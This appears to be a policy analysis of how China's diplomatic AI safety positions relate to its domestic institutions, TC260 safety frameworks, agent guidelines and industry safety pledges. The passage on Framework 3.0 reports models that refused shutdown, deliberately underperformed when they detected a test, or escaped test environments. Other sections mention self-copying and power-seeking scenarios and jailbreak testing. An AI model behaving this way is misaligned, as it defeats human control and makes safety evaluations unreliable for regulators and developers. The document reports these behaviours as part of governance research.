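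The 2025 Action Plan came out five months after the Paris statement, so comparing the two gives a rough measure of the experts' influence on the state's position. Both texts suggest that leading AI countries help developing ones through shared platforms for safety assessment, but the Action Plan has nothing like the Paris statement's passages on terrorists and existential risk. The offer of help would have been the easiest part for the government to accept, and the plan's drafters could have thought of it without CnAISDA.

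Singer and colleagues had proposed the 2025 conference as an early test of CnAISDA's influence in China, based on how seriously top leaders engaged with frontier safety and whether concrete commitments followed. The new commitment on frontier risks appeared in the expanded industry pledge from CAICT and other institutions, not in the Action Plan. By that test, CnAISDA's members were making some progress with companies but had little visible effect on the state's main text.

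### Who tests the models

The most important question for developers is whether CnAISDA tests models. Asia Society reported in mid-2026 that the network did not, although several of its members did. But Asia Society cited Singer and colleagues' paper, which was by then a year old, so its report is not really new evidence.

A more recent indication is a workshop that CnAISDA organised in Shanghai on 18 July 2026, described in the Institute for AI International Governance's notice *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). More than 70 people took part, including embassy officials and members of delegations from Britain, the United States and India. Yao described his Tsinghua team's progress on safety benchmarks and on automating the evaluation of frontier models. He named misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion" as the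 main risks. A researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a model for rating how mature an organisation's safety capabilities are.

Member institutions did all the technical work described in the notice, which mentions no model that CnAISDA had tested. CnAISDA said it planned to advance research on frontier safety evaluation, promote standards and support international dialogue. The evaluation research could lead to a testing programme, but 17 months after the launch the network still seemed to be mainly a way for testers to meet each other and foreigners.

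In Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Paul Triolo writes that the Shanghai AI Laboratory may be the most capable tester among the members. It has a large evaluation platform, OpenCompass, and knows how frontier models work because it trains its own. But training its own models also makes it an awkward national tester, because Alibaba or DeepSeek would have to give an unreleased model to a competitor. Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory could demand such access, or that its findings automatically affected whether regulators approved a model.

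The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, can't block a release either, and developers work with it voluntarily. Yet OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let it evaluate advanced models. Asia Society thought that CnAISDA had good relations with the leading Chinese laboratories, but saw no sign that testers and developers in China worked together as closely as those in the United States. Access to models before release is therefore the clearest advantage the American centre has over Chinese testers.

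Triolo is more optimistic about the network as a whole. He thinks foreigners who kept asking where China's safety institute was may have been asking the wrong question, because China often spreads responsibility for a technology across overlapping institutions. In his account, organizations in Shanghai build much of the testing infrastructure while researchers in Beijing work out which risks to test for. This could produce good tests, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for checking each new frontier model.

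### WAICO and Xi's speech

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is more directly connected to the 2023 Initiative. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called it a "natural development" of the Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China proposed WAICO at the 2025 World AI Conference, and 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, as Stan (2026) reported in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*.

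Under the agreement, WAICO is an independent intergovernmental body that promotes cooperation on AI and its governance. It should also help AI develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The ministry's summary does not mention model testing or duties for companies.

The standing committee of China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, according to the decision published in Beijing Daily. Three days later, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify it and that WAICO now had 38 founding members. He also said WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South (mainly developing countries), according to the business news outlet Yicai.

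WAICO could still take up safety testing. Alvin Wang Graylin, another contributor to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, heard several people at the conference support an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. But he described WAICO itself as a project for infrastructure and capacity building.

Xi gave his first keynote at the conference on 17 July. He asked how humans can get along with thinking machines, and how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions. He called for greater awareness of risk and for AI that is "secure and controllable", according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026). Xinhua's English report does not include the Initiative's phrase "human control". "Controllable" is closer to the softer wording of the 2025 Action Plan.

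People who attended the conference differed on how much the safety remarks meant. Triolo called them groundbreaking, and a leading safety researcher joked to him that they "could have been written by me". Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance, noted that Xi distinguished risks internal to AI systems from external ones. She thought this overlapped with Western concerns about misaligned models and misuse. Graylin, however, found that Chinese regulators still focused mainly on political content and that developers treated safety as a matter of compliance. He expected proposals about loss of control to make little progress, and thought cooperation against cyber, biological and chemical misuse had better prospects.

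Xi also promised that China would improve its laws, regulations, application standards and ethical guidelines so that AI remains safe, reliable and controllable, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). This is one of the more direct links between China's position abroad and its rules at home, because he was speaking to foreign leaders about domestic law. Still, the reported promise has no deadline and doesn't mention testing. His offers to developing countries were much more concrete and included 5,000 places in AI training programmes over five years.

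### Less talk of safety abroad

If China built safety bodies to join international safety talks, it matters whether other governments still want those talks. In *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (2026), Yao Xu and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reviewed the year after the Action Plan. They found that governments had turned to promoting AI, while security issues "have relatively weakened in emphasis".

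Most of the Fudan authors' examples are Western. The Paris summit and the 2026 summit in India gave more attention to innovation and investment than to safety. Britain and the United States renamed their safety institutes, and the G7 countries issued a statement on AI and prosperity. The Fudan authors presented China as giving equal weight to development and security, which is how the Chinese government describes its policy. But they acknowledged that China, like the United States, tends to avoid early legislation that could hold back innovation.

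CnAISDA arrived just as the discussion it was meant to join was losing political support. A government that mainly wanted a place in safety talks would now have less reason to fund safety experts. But Singer and colleagues thought the American retreat might leave a gap in international leadership that China could partly fill.

The Fudan report also gives another reason to build testing capacity. Yao Xu and colleagues wrote that China and the United States both want other countries to adopt their evaluation frameworks, compliance templates and risk categories. A country needs a working evaluation system before it can persuade others to use it. This motive could remain even if safety summits ended, and it fits the mutual recognition sought in the Action Plan. But a system designed for export would not have to cover catastrophic risks.

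The Fudan scholars observed that governments were losing interest in safety, but they still favoured a broader system. They proposed international red lines for the failure of highly autonomous systems and for AI attacks on critical infrastructure, with humans keeping final control. They also described model evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, as a growing part of the safety agenda.

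### A substitute for domestic rules, or a first step

China may have used representation abroad as a substitute for rules at home. CnAISDA let China answer foreign questions about frontier risk without requiring anything of DeepSeek or Alibaba. The government gave it no visible budget or power to test, and then put its main diplomatic effort into WAICO, which concentrates on development. AI Frontiers described CnAISDA as more of an engagement platform than the supervision system the party had called for in 2024.

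The other reading is that representation came first because it was politically easier, and that rules may follow. CnAISDA's leaders have more influence in China than most foreign safety campaigners have in their own countries. Xue chairs a national expert committee on AI governance, and CAICT already assesses companies' models. A major state-backed testing institution has also extended its safety benchmark to frontier risks, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. In April 2025, two months after the Paris launch, the party's Politburo held a study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues took this as a sign that the CnAISDA group might be influencing the leadership.

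That evidence is suggestive at best. DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025, which gave the Politburo another obvious reason to discuss AI. Several CnAISDA members had also tested models before the network existed, so it may have had little effect on their later tests.

The substitute reading better explains what the government has done so far, but it doesn't rule out a later effect. Officials may have wanted little more than a place in international discussions, while the experts who took part wanted testing and gained a better position from which to ask for it. The clearest sign that the experts' influence is growing would be developers starting to give a CnAISDA member their models before release, or a regulator starting to rely on that member's results. By mid-2026 there was little public evidence of either.

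Pressure for stricter rules may also come from officials who have little to do with safety diplomacy. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for China to quickly create a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). His ministry has powers that scholars at Tsinghua lack. If it obtained such a system, developers might have to test more for domestic security reasons, whatever China had promised abroad.

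New talks with the United States could still change how China organizes safety testing. Beijing announced a government dialogue on AI as an outcome of the May 2026 summit between Xi and President Donald Trump. Asia Society thought these talks could push China to concentrate its testing capacity in a few CnAISDA members and give them more power, since American negotiators would need counterparts who could both evaluate a model and speak for the state.

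## How the documents' wording reached domestic regulators

China's position abroad could also have reached developers through the ministries, without pressure from foreign officials or Chinese scientists. Because the 2023 Initiative carried Xi's name, agencies could cite it and officials had a reason to show that they were carrying it out. If that work included a testing standard, wording from a diplomatic speech could become a task for engineers. An agency would first have to fill in the details that the Initiative leaves open.

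### The proposal of November 2023

The most traceable case began two weeks after Xi's speech, when TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, held a Standards Week from 1 to 4 November 2023. Gao Lin, director of the CAC's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, proposed four ways there to implement and promote the Initiative. One was to use it as a guiding framework for developing standards, according to SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China.

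TC260 works under the CAC, so its members had good reason to listen to Gao. Still, SESEC's account mentions no deadline, particular standard or testing. The committee could have done most of what Gao proposed without writing a standard, because his other three proposals were mostly about publicity: making the Initiative part of international exchanges, discussing it at major events, and promoting it on various platforms.

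### Version 1.0 of the safety framework

Ten months later TC260 published version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The committee named the Initiative in the preface and copied parts of the Initiative's text. The version of the Initiative that China resubmitted to the UN in 2025 opens by calling AI a new area of human development, then calls for "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable" security, with equal weight on development and security. Both passages appear in the first two pages of the framework's official English translation, which SESEC reproduced. Further on, the framework closely copies the Initiative's testing clause, proposing "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels".

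The Initiative's wording therefore reached a domestic technical document, but its effect there is harder to determine because the parts on catastrophic risk have no model in the Initiative. TC260 warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design or make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, a subject the Initiative never mentions. It also described a future AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to seize control from humans. According to The Straits Times, this was the first explicit scenario of that kind in a Chinese AI safety framework. TC260 listed it last among the "ethical risks", after discrimination and the disruption of traditional social order.

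A table at the end of version 1.0 lists countermeasures for each risk, but none of those for the two catastrophic risks is a test. For AI that escapes control, TC260 recommended emergency management measures in key sectors, such as government departments. Against weapons misuse, it recommended removing features that people might abuse and tracing what customers use a system for. Elsewhere it told developers to keep sensitive weapons data out of training. Excluding that data is sensible, but it doesn't show what the finished model can do, since the model might still piece together dangerous knowledge from ordinary chemistry and biology.

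TC260 asked developers to run regular safety evaluations, define the goals and scope beforehand, and build varied sets of test questions. It also asked them to combine manual and automated testing, use sandboxes (isolated environments where a model can do no damage), and write detailed reports with plans for improvement. But it did not name any dangerous capabilities to test for or say who should receive the reports. A developer could satisfy all these items by testing with the CAC's political questions and keeping the reports to itself.

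The guidance on sharing information also lacks detail. Under it, companies that offer AI services should promptly tell the authorities about safety incidents and vulnerabilities in systems already running. TC260 also wanted the capacities and safety risks of AI products "properly" disclosed, but did not specify whether that includes test results.

In version 1.0, TC260 proposed that the state register AI systems above "a certain threshold" of computing and reasoning capacity and require safety protection for them from design through maintenance. The proposal could have singled out frontier models, but it gave no number for the threshold.

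Version 1.0 also shifts the Initiative's strongest demand on developers, to keep AI under human control, to users in key sectors, who should make sure that AI products "remain subject to human control". The guidelines for developers have no equivalent. A hospital can decide when a doctor must approve a chatbot's advice, but it can hardly find out whether the underlying model would resist being switched off, which the developer is much better placed to test.

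### Version 2.0 and the five risk levels

TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre, which is also under the CAC, released version 2.0 of the framework in September 2025. It covers catastrophic risks in more depth. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) quotes its warning that AI might make sudden "leaps" in intelligence, then start to copy itself and seek power. The drafters also explained that extremists or terrorists could get weapons knowledge from a model, because its training data may include the basics and some systems can look up further documents while they answer.

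This passage is evidence that China's domestic texts don't simply take their wording from its foreign position. The 2025 Action Plan, published only seven weeks earlier, omitted the Initiative's passage on terrorists. If TC260 had been following the newest international document, its framework would probably have given terrorists less prominence too. Instead it gave them more, so TC260 must have had other reasons to include them.

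The countermeasures in version 2.0 again concentrate on prevention and emergency control. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) listed excluding weapons data from training, along with "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. They found the treatment of open models unsatisfying. Version 2.0's drafters warned that criminals could turn such models into malicious ones, but proposed only to strengthen assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others built on it. A developer could do that assessment without checking whether its model, working as designed, would help someone attack a power grid.

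*AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* also recommends "establishing an AI safety assessment system" and defines risk levels more fully than before. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, there are five levels, from low to extremely serious, based on where people use the AI, how widely they use it, and how intelligent it is. Because of the last criterion, even a general-purpose model advertised for a harmless use might need capability tests before anyone could grade it.

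Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for this grading. The grading work is the best candidate for a practical effect of the Initiative, because Xi called for testing by risk level and TC260 then repeated the call in version 1.0, defined levels in version 2.0, and began a standard. But the European Union's AI Act also sorts systems by risk, so Chinese drafters had another prominent example to follow. The planned standard's title refers to grading AI "applications", so it may cover a medical chatbot but not the general model underneath. Grading helps with catastrophic risk only if the grade determines which tests a developer must run.

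### Who the frameworks are for

Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework is voluntary. The CAC's announcement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, calls it a "technical document" of the standards committee. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists it among frameworks that offer non-binding guidance.

Sheehan and Singer asked whether the framework was mainly diplomacy or mainly a domestic plan, and concluded that its main audience was domestic, which seems right. The link to the Initiative and the official English translations suggest a foreign audience. But the CAC released version 2.0 at its own cybersecurity week in China rather than at the UN General Assembly a week later, where China presented a different AI initiative. The acknowledgments include Alibaba and Huawei, and within four months of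 version 1.0's release, TC260 had drafted a list of the technical standards needed to carry it out. A domestic audience makes the framework more likely to affect developers, but it also weakens the case that TC260 wrote it to support China's position abroad.

Sheehan and Singer expected China to turn such guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States does. The finished standards they mentioned cover the labelling of AI-generated content, which is close to the CAC's traditional work. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes a similar divide, with content safety in China's binding rules and catastrophic risk in its non-binding documents. It also cites research on how non-binding guidance in China becomes binding over time, so the sections on weapons and loss of control could still become mandatory. The speed of the labelling standards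 is only weak evidence that this will happen, because the CAC already knew how to regulate content and had long wanted to.

### Version 3.0 and a new text to cite

In version 3.0, of September 2026, TC260 called for research on common principles for dealing with "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险) from AI. It also described models that had refused to shut down, deliberately performed worse when they noticed a test to get a better safety result, or broken out of a test environment into real outside systems. TC260 acknowledged that such behaviour makes safety evaluations less reliable. This is a serious problem for any regime that relies on question banks, since a model that recognises the questions may behave well only during the test.

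Version 3.0 also contains the Initiative's demand that AI "always" remain under human control and its word for malicious use (恶用), neither of which is in the Action Plan. Yet the preface doesn't name the Initiative, and TC260 wrote there that it was seeking answers to four "questions of the times". These are apparently the four questions in Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026), an article on Xi's speech at the World AI Conference that July. Besides the two on thinking machines and algorithms, they concern how governance can keep pace with technology and how to achieve inclusiveness. According to The Straits Times, Xi also said in the speech that AI should always remain under human control, so TC260 could have taken the phrase from the speech.

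Officials also changed their account of why they had written version 2.0. In 2025 the CAC attributed only version 1.0 to the Initiative, and attributed version 2.0 to the rapid progress of AI. A year later the release notice for version 3.0, in Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), presented both earlier versions as implementing the Initiative, though version 2.0 itself had not changed. Officials can apparently add a link to the Initiative after the fact, so the link alone is weak evidence of why the work began.

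Officials were more specific about who should do the testing. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped to draft version 3.0, described an arrangement in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results, and regulators make spot checks. If regulators applied this arrangement to dangerous capabilities, a developer could no longer be the only judge of its own model. But Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, said compliance testing still had gaps. He wanted regular professional tests for poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of safety guardrails, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). He did not mention tests for weapons knowledge or loss of control.

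Version 3.0 is voluntary too. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, expected it to serve as a benchmark that regulators may follow when supervising AI products. A company might therefore adopt parts of it early, in case an inspector later asks about them. That is a real incentive, but a developer guessing what inspectors want would presumably start with political content, which inspectors already check.

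### Agents and the state benchmark

In May 2026 the CAC issued joint guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with much less supervision than a chatbot. The guidelines require developers to get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. They list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities. They also give users the final say over an agent's decisions.

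"Operational loss of control" could cover both an office agent that keeps deleting files after its owner tells it to stop and an agent that copies itself to another company's servers. A developer that prepared for the first problem would build some of the tools it needs for the second, such as a reliable way to interrupt the agent. It would not necessarily learn whether a more capable model would try to get around those tools. The Straits Times described the guidelines as more specific rules that followed from the CAC's earlier principles, but mentioned no reference to the Initiative, no penalties and no duty to publish test results.

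The safety benchmark that Chen reported in July 2026 comes from a different part of the government. The National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, which MIIT leads, was recruiting companies and experts to help build it. The centre said that existing frameworks did not meet complex governance needs and that industry needed a standard testing platform to support compliance. Chen's report does not mention the Initiative or the Action Plan.

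The benchmark is to cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. Its methods will include automated fuzzing (feeding a system many odd or malformed inputs to see what breaks) and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model past its safety barriers). Jailbreak tests are also useful for assessing catastrophic risk, but none of the six dimensions is about weapons, cyberattacks or escape from human control.

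The centre plans to test for 31 risks. The mandatory content-safety standard also lists 31, so the centre may have adopted that list, though the match could be a coincidence. Chen reported no plan to publish the results. Since the aim is to support compliance, a company might well receive its score privately.

### The rules that bind

The one mandatory regime, the CAC's algorithm registry, predates the Initiative and so can't be credited to it. The CAC created the registry under its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, then adapted it for generative AI under the Interim Measures of July 2023. Developers filed 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment. CAC teams mainly checked whether models gave acceptable answers to politically sensitive questions. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), an English translation of the current content-safety standard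 by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, includes a note expressing doubt that officials can enforce the standard's stricter parts while companies compete so hard and replace their models so quickly.

China still has no national AI law. Such a law could make catastrophic-risk tests compulsory. Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. But that research could continue for years without producing a bill, and Sun's reported remarks did not commit China to any particular test.

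The table compares the instruments. "None reported" means that press accounts of the instrument mention nothing of the kind.

| | Cites the 2023 Initiative? | Binding? | Covers catastrophic risks? | Requires published results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework 1.0 (2024) | Yes, as its purpose | No | Yes, without specific tests | No |
| Framework 2.0 (2025) | Yes, as the purpose of version 1.0 | No | Yes, in more detail | No |
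| Framework 3.0 (2026) | Not in its preface | No | Yes, including models that deceive testers | No |
| Agent guidelines (May 2026) | None reported | Duties for developers, but no reported penalties | Possibly, as "operational loss of control" | None reported |
| MIIT centre's benchmark (July 2026) | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Assessment of generative AI services (2023) | No, it came first | Yes | Mainly covers content | No, developers file with the CAC |

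No instrument in the table requires developers to run specific tests for catastrophic risk. The texts that cover catastrophic risk most fully are voluntary.

### Telling a ritual citation from a working one

A citation of the Initiative in a document's preface may be only a customary show of deference to the leader, in a document that would have been written anyway. It may also have a practical effect, for example by persuading a reluctant agency to pay for a test. The preface would look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

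Changes in what TC260 and CAICT cited suggest that the agencies had their own reasons for the work and cited whichever leadership text was most current. TC260 replaced the Initiative in its preface with Xi's newer questions, and its treatment of catastrophic risk became more explicit. CAICT had cited the Initiative in December 2024, but it opened the preface to its January 2026 safety report with the State Council's "AI+" policy of August 2025, a domestic plan for spreading AI through the economy. TC260's case is less clear-cut because Xi's 2026 speech was also part of China's diplomacy. The committee may still have taken its mandate from a text meant for foreigners, even if that text was no longer the Initiative.

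If TC260's files contained a draft list of AI risks from before 18 October 2023, the Initiative could hardly have prompted it. The case for real influence would be much stronger if the work began after Gao's proposal and the minutes showed members discussing how to carry out the testing clause. The copied wording in version 1.0 suggests that the drafters consulted the Initiative, but it doesn't show that they would otherwise have written a weaker text. On weapons and loss of control, they went beyond anything they could have copied.

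The most convincing evidence would be a decision that the Initiative changed. For example, MIIT might have opposed a costly test for biological risks but given way because the CAC could cite Xi's words. Or a regulator might have cited the testing clause when it asked Alibaba for dangerous-capability results before a release. Either would probably appear in a budget or a work order with a deadline, or be remembered by an official willing to talk. Gao's proposal is the closest known thing to such an order, but according to SESEC, he did not ask for any test.

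## The safety pledge Chinese companies signed in December 2024

Companies can also promise to run safety tests that no regulator has ordered, and the 2024 Declaration encouraged such self-discipline. Five months later, on 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*.

The AIIA, the company consortium that MIIT guides, launched the pledge. CAICT, MIIT's think tank, has managed the follow-up. Yu Xiaohui is both CAICT's president and the AIIA's secretary-general, according to Secrss, so a company that deals with one organization is largely dealing with the other.

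The signatories include seven of the nine main developers: Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Z.ai (then called Zhipu), MiniMax and, through its subsidiary Volcano Engine, ByteDance. Moonshot and StepFun are not on the list. In the English copy of the pledge by the China AI Industry Alliance (2024), DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest" and MiniMax as "Xiyu".

### The six commitments

Under Commitment I, each company appoints a safety leader, sets up a team to assess risks, and manages risk throughout a model's development and use. It also sets "realistic safety risk baselines" and takes "appropriate" safety measures for open-source releases. The pledge does not define "appropriate". For a company about to publish a model's weights, it might mean testing the model without the hosted service's filters, or it might mean putting a warning in the licence.

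Commitment II commits signatories to having specialist red teams rigorously test models before each release or update. For large models, the priorities are general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, along with performance in fields such as industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. These tests would reveal whether a model recommends the wrong dose of a medicine, but a company could complete them without learning whether the model helps someone make a poison.

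In Commitments III and IV, which cover data and infrastructure, companies pledge to guard against data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from), encrypt operating data, run regular penetration tests (simulated break-ins) and prepare for security incidents. Good security also helps prevent catastrophic misuse, since a thief who copies an unreleased model can strip out its safeguards. But the pledge mentions business secrets and user data, not model weights, and many signatories release their weights publicly.

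In Commitment V, on transparency, companies pledge to disclose their safety measures, describe a model's capabilities, suitable uses and limits, and inform the public of potential risks through model documentation or service agreements. The listed disclosures do not include test results. A line in the terms of service saying that the model may make mistakes would partly meet the commitment.

Commitment VI comes closest to addressing catastrophic risk. It commits companies to assessing the risks of new applications such as agents and embodied AI (AI in robots), including bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements", and to sharing their research findings with the public. "Uncontrollable elements" could cover an agent that resists being switched off, but also a factory robot that swings its arm at the wrong moment. A company could also meet the research-sharing part by publishing work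 on agents in general, without testing the model it is about to release.

### Comparison with the Seoul commitments

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024). Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them. Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit.

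The central promise in the Seoul text is to set thresholds. A company decides in advance at what point a model's severe risks would be intolerable, explains how it would reduce them, and checks how close the model is to that point. If it can't bring the risk back below the threshold, it doesn't develop or deploy the model. For example, if the threshold is a model that can guide an untrained person through laboratory work that now takes a specialist, the company has to measure how much the model helps untrained people to know whether it has crossed the threshold. A general promise of red-teaming doesn't require any particular test like this.

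| | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Chinese pledge, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Frontier models and systems | AI models in general, with priorities for large ones |
| Dangers | "Severe risks", with examples from each company | Errors in important fields, data leaks, break-ins, bias, "uncontrollable elements" |
| Time of testing | Before release and, as appropriate, before and during training | Before release or update |
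| Red-teaming | Internal and external, for severe and novel threats | By specialists, for unspecified threats |
| Thresholds | Yes, with reasons | "Realistic safety risk baselines" |
| If a model crosses a threshold | Reduce the risk, or do not develop or deploy | — |
| Outside evaluators | Consider their results, as appropriate | — (general oversight by "all stakeholders") |
| Publication | A safety framework and how the company carries it out, with exceptions | Safety measures, capabilities, limits, potential risks, research findings |
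| Open-source releases | — | "Appropriate" safety measures |
| Security | Unreleased model weights | Training data, user data, hardware and software |

A company could use the "baselines" in the Chinese pledge as thresholds if it attached consequences to them. The 2025 version, which kept this commitment, describes the baselines in Chinese as ones that "fit actual needs" (符合实际需求). This gives a company a lot of freedom to set them at levels its current models already pass.

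Under the Seoul text, a company should consider testing during training, while the Chinese signatories promised tests only before a release or update. This difference also matters because a model that might copy itself or deceive its developers is a danger inside the company before its release.

The Seoul text also has gaps. It doesn't mention biological weapons or cyberattacks, it lets each company choose its own thresholds, and it doesn't explicitly require results for each model. Companies may withhold information if disclosing it would increase risk or reveal too much commercial information, though they should still share it with trusted parties such as their home governments.

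One clause in it could have connected China's diplomacy to company testing, because it calls for a company's thresholds to align with relevant international agreements to which its home government is a party. For Zhipu, these would include the Biological Weapons Convention but not the 2023 Initiative, which is a Chinese proposal rather than an agreement.

MiniMax and 01.AI, a start-up that had also signed the Chinese pledge, joined the Seoul commitments on 7 February 2025 (MLex, 2025). Signatories were supposed to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit, three days later. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), an American organisation that grades AI companies on safety, still listed DeepSeek and Alibaba as non-signatories. Neither of these two leading publishers of open weights had therefore promised, in either pledge, to hold back a model that was too dangerous.

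In October 2025 AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments. A month later the Future of Life Institute reported that Z.ai had published its safety framework and was in the process of implementing it. The two reports could both be right if AI Frontiers counted only full implementation, or if Z.ai published its framework between the two reports.

### Whether the pledge came from Seoul or Shanghai

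Singer argued that there was good reason to think the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese pledge, since the two made similar promises, sometimes in identical language. He thought the pledge followed a familiar pattern, in which China prepares to join an international effort by first starting a domestic project in the party's own vocabulary. An idea lasts longer in Chinese policy if officials can trace it to Chinese roots. He saw the same pattern in the 2023 Initiative, released shortly before the Bletchley summit.

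His account also suggests that the thresholds were dropped because fixed red lines might have looked like a return to heavy regulation when the government was trying to reassure companies.

The AIIA may instead have been carrying out the 2024 Declaration. The timing fits, the Declaration encouraged self-discipline norms such as this pledge, and MIIT co-hosted the conference that released it. But the pledge mentions neither the Declaration nor the Initiative, although TC260 had named the Initiative in its safety framework only three months earlier. That omission would be odd if the pledge was mainly meant to implement either document.

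The pledge's content also suggests that it drew on the Seoul text. The Declaration doesn't mention red teams or safety teams inside companies. Under the Seoul text, companies report a model's "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", and under the Chinese pledge they provide information on its "capabilities, applicable fields, and limitations". Both texts also end their lists of good practice with a promise to use AI to address major challenges facing the world or society.

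CAICT's own writing is consistent with the pledge having both Chinese and international origins. In the preface to its risk report of the same month, CAICT cited Xi's Initiative but also wrote that it had drawn widely on international action, the efforts of other economies and industry practice. According to Concordia AI, when CAICT later asked signatories how they were carrying out the pledge, it referred them to two well-known American frontier safety frameworks, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

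Singer's explanation therefore accounts better for the content of the pledge. The Declaration may have made it easier for MIIT's institutions to organise the pledge, but they had organised an industry pledge before, in 2019 and 2020, and might have done so again without the Declaration. If Chinese companies were mainly following foreign examples, there was some international influence on them, but it came more from what foreign companies had promised than from what China had told other governments.

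### What "red-teaming" meant to the signatories

Companies can still use similar words for different tests. Colville, of the China Media Project, criticised Singer for reading the pledge as a sign of agreement on catastrophic risk. He pointed out that ten of the 17 signatories had contributed to the CAC's content-safety standard, under which red-teaming largely means running the question bank. Work on the standard had begun by February 2024, so the companies knew of it when they signed.

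Colville also asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture, a subject treated as a threat to national unity in a set of sample test questions. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named no programmes and instead praised the government's cultural policy. Alibaba's model named some programmes, along with government initiatives.

Colville's evidence shows that signatories train their models to satisfy political rules. It doesn't show that they do no other red-teaming, and the fields in Commitment II, such as medicine and finance, go well beyond political content. But his point holds for anyone judging compliance, because a company could reasonably count the content tests for its CAC filing as red-teaming.

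### The July 2025 version

CAICT and other institutions released an expanded pledge on the same day as the Action Plan. Concordia AI found that the new version kept the first five commitments unchanged.

In the revised Commitment VI, companies promise to prevent risks "in frontier fields", assess how people might abuse AI there, and guard against abuse in "high-risk scenarios". This is closer to catastrophic-risk testing than anything in the first version. But the new text leaves "frontier fields" undefined and drops the references to agents and robots, along with the phrase "uncontrollable elements", which was the only wording in the pledge that could cover a loss of human control. Yu, who heads the organisation in charge of the pledge, warned at the launch that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials, but the text does not mention these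 dangers.

In the new Commitment VII, on international cooperation, companies promise to take part in global discussions on AI safety, share experience in assessing and reducing risks, and help narrow the gap in AI skills between countries. The last promise has little to do with testing but is close to what China offers developing countries in its own documents. The revision therefore brought the pledge closer to the state's foreign policy, whatever its origin.

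Other details suggest that the pledge had a foreign audience. In the bilingual text that Secrss republished, the Chinese version describes self-discipline as key to gaining "the trust of society" (社会信任), where the English version has "the trust of the international community." In its accompanying notice, CAICT reported that foreign participants had highly praised the voluntary commitments, and it promised to contribute "Chinese wisdom" to global AI safety governance.

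It is less clear whom the revised text binds. AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek and other important companies were conspicuously absent from the second round. A reader disputed this in the comments, arguing that the new version was a plan for future work that no company had yet been asked to sign. The text partly supports the reader, since its "we" refers to the members of CnAISDA, which are universities, laboratories and think tanks, and the republished version lists no companies. DeepSeek's absence is therefore weak evidence that it had backed out, particularly since CAICT's website showed the original 17 companies alongside five new ones.

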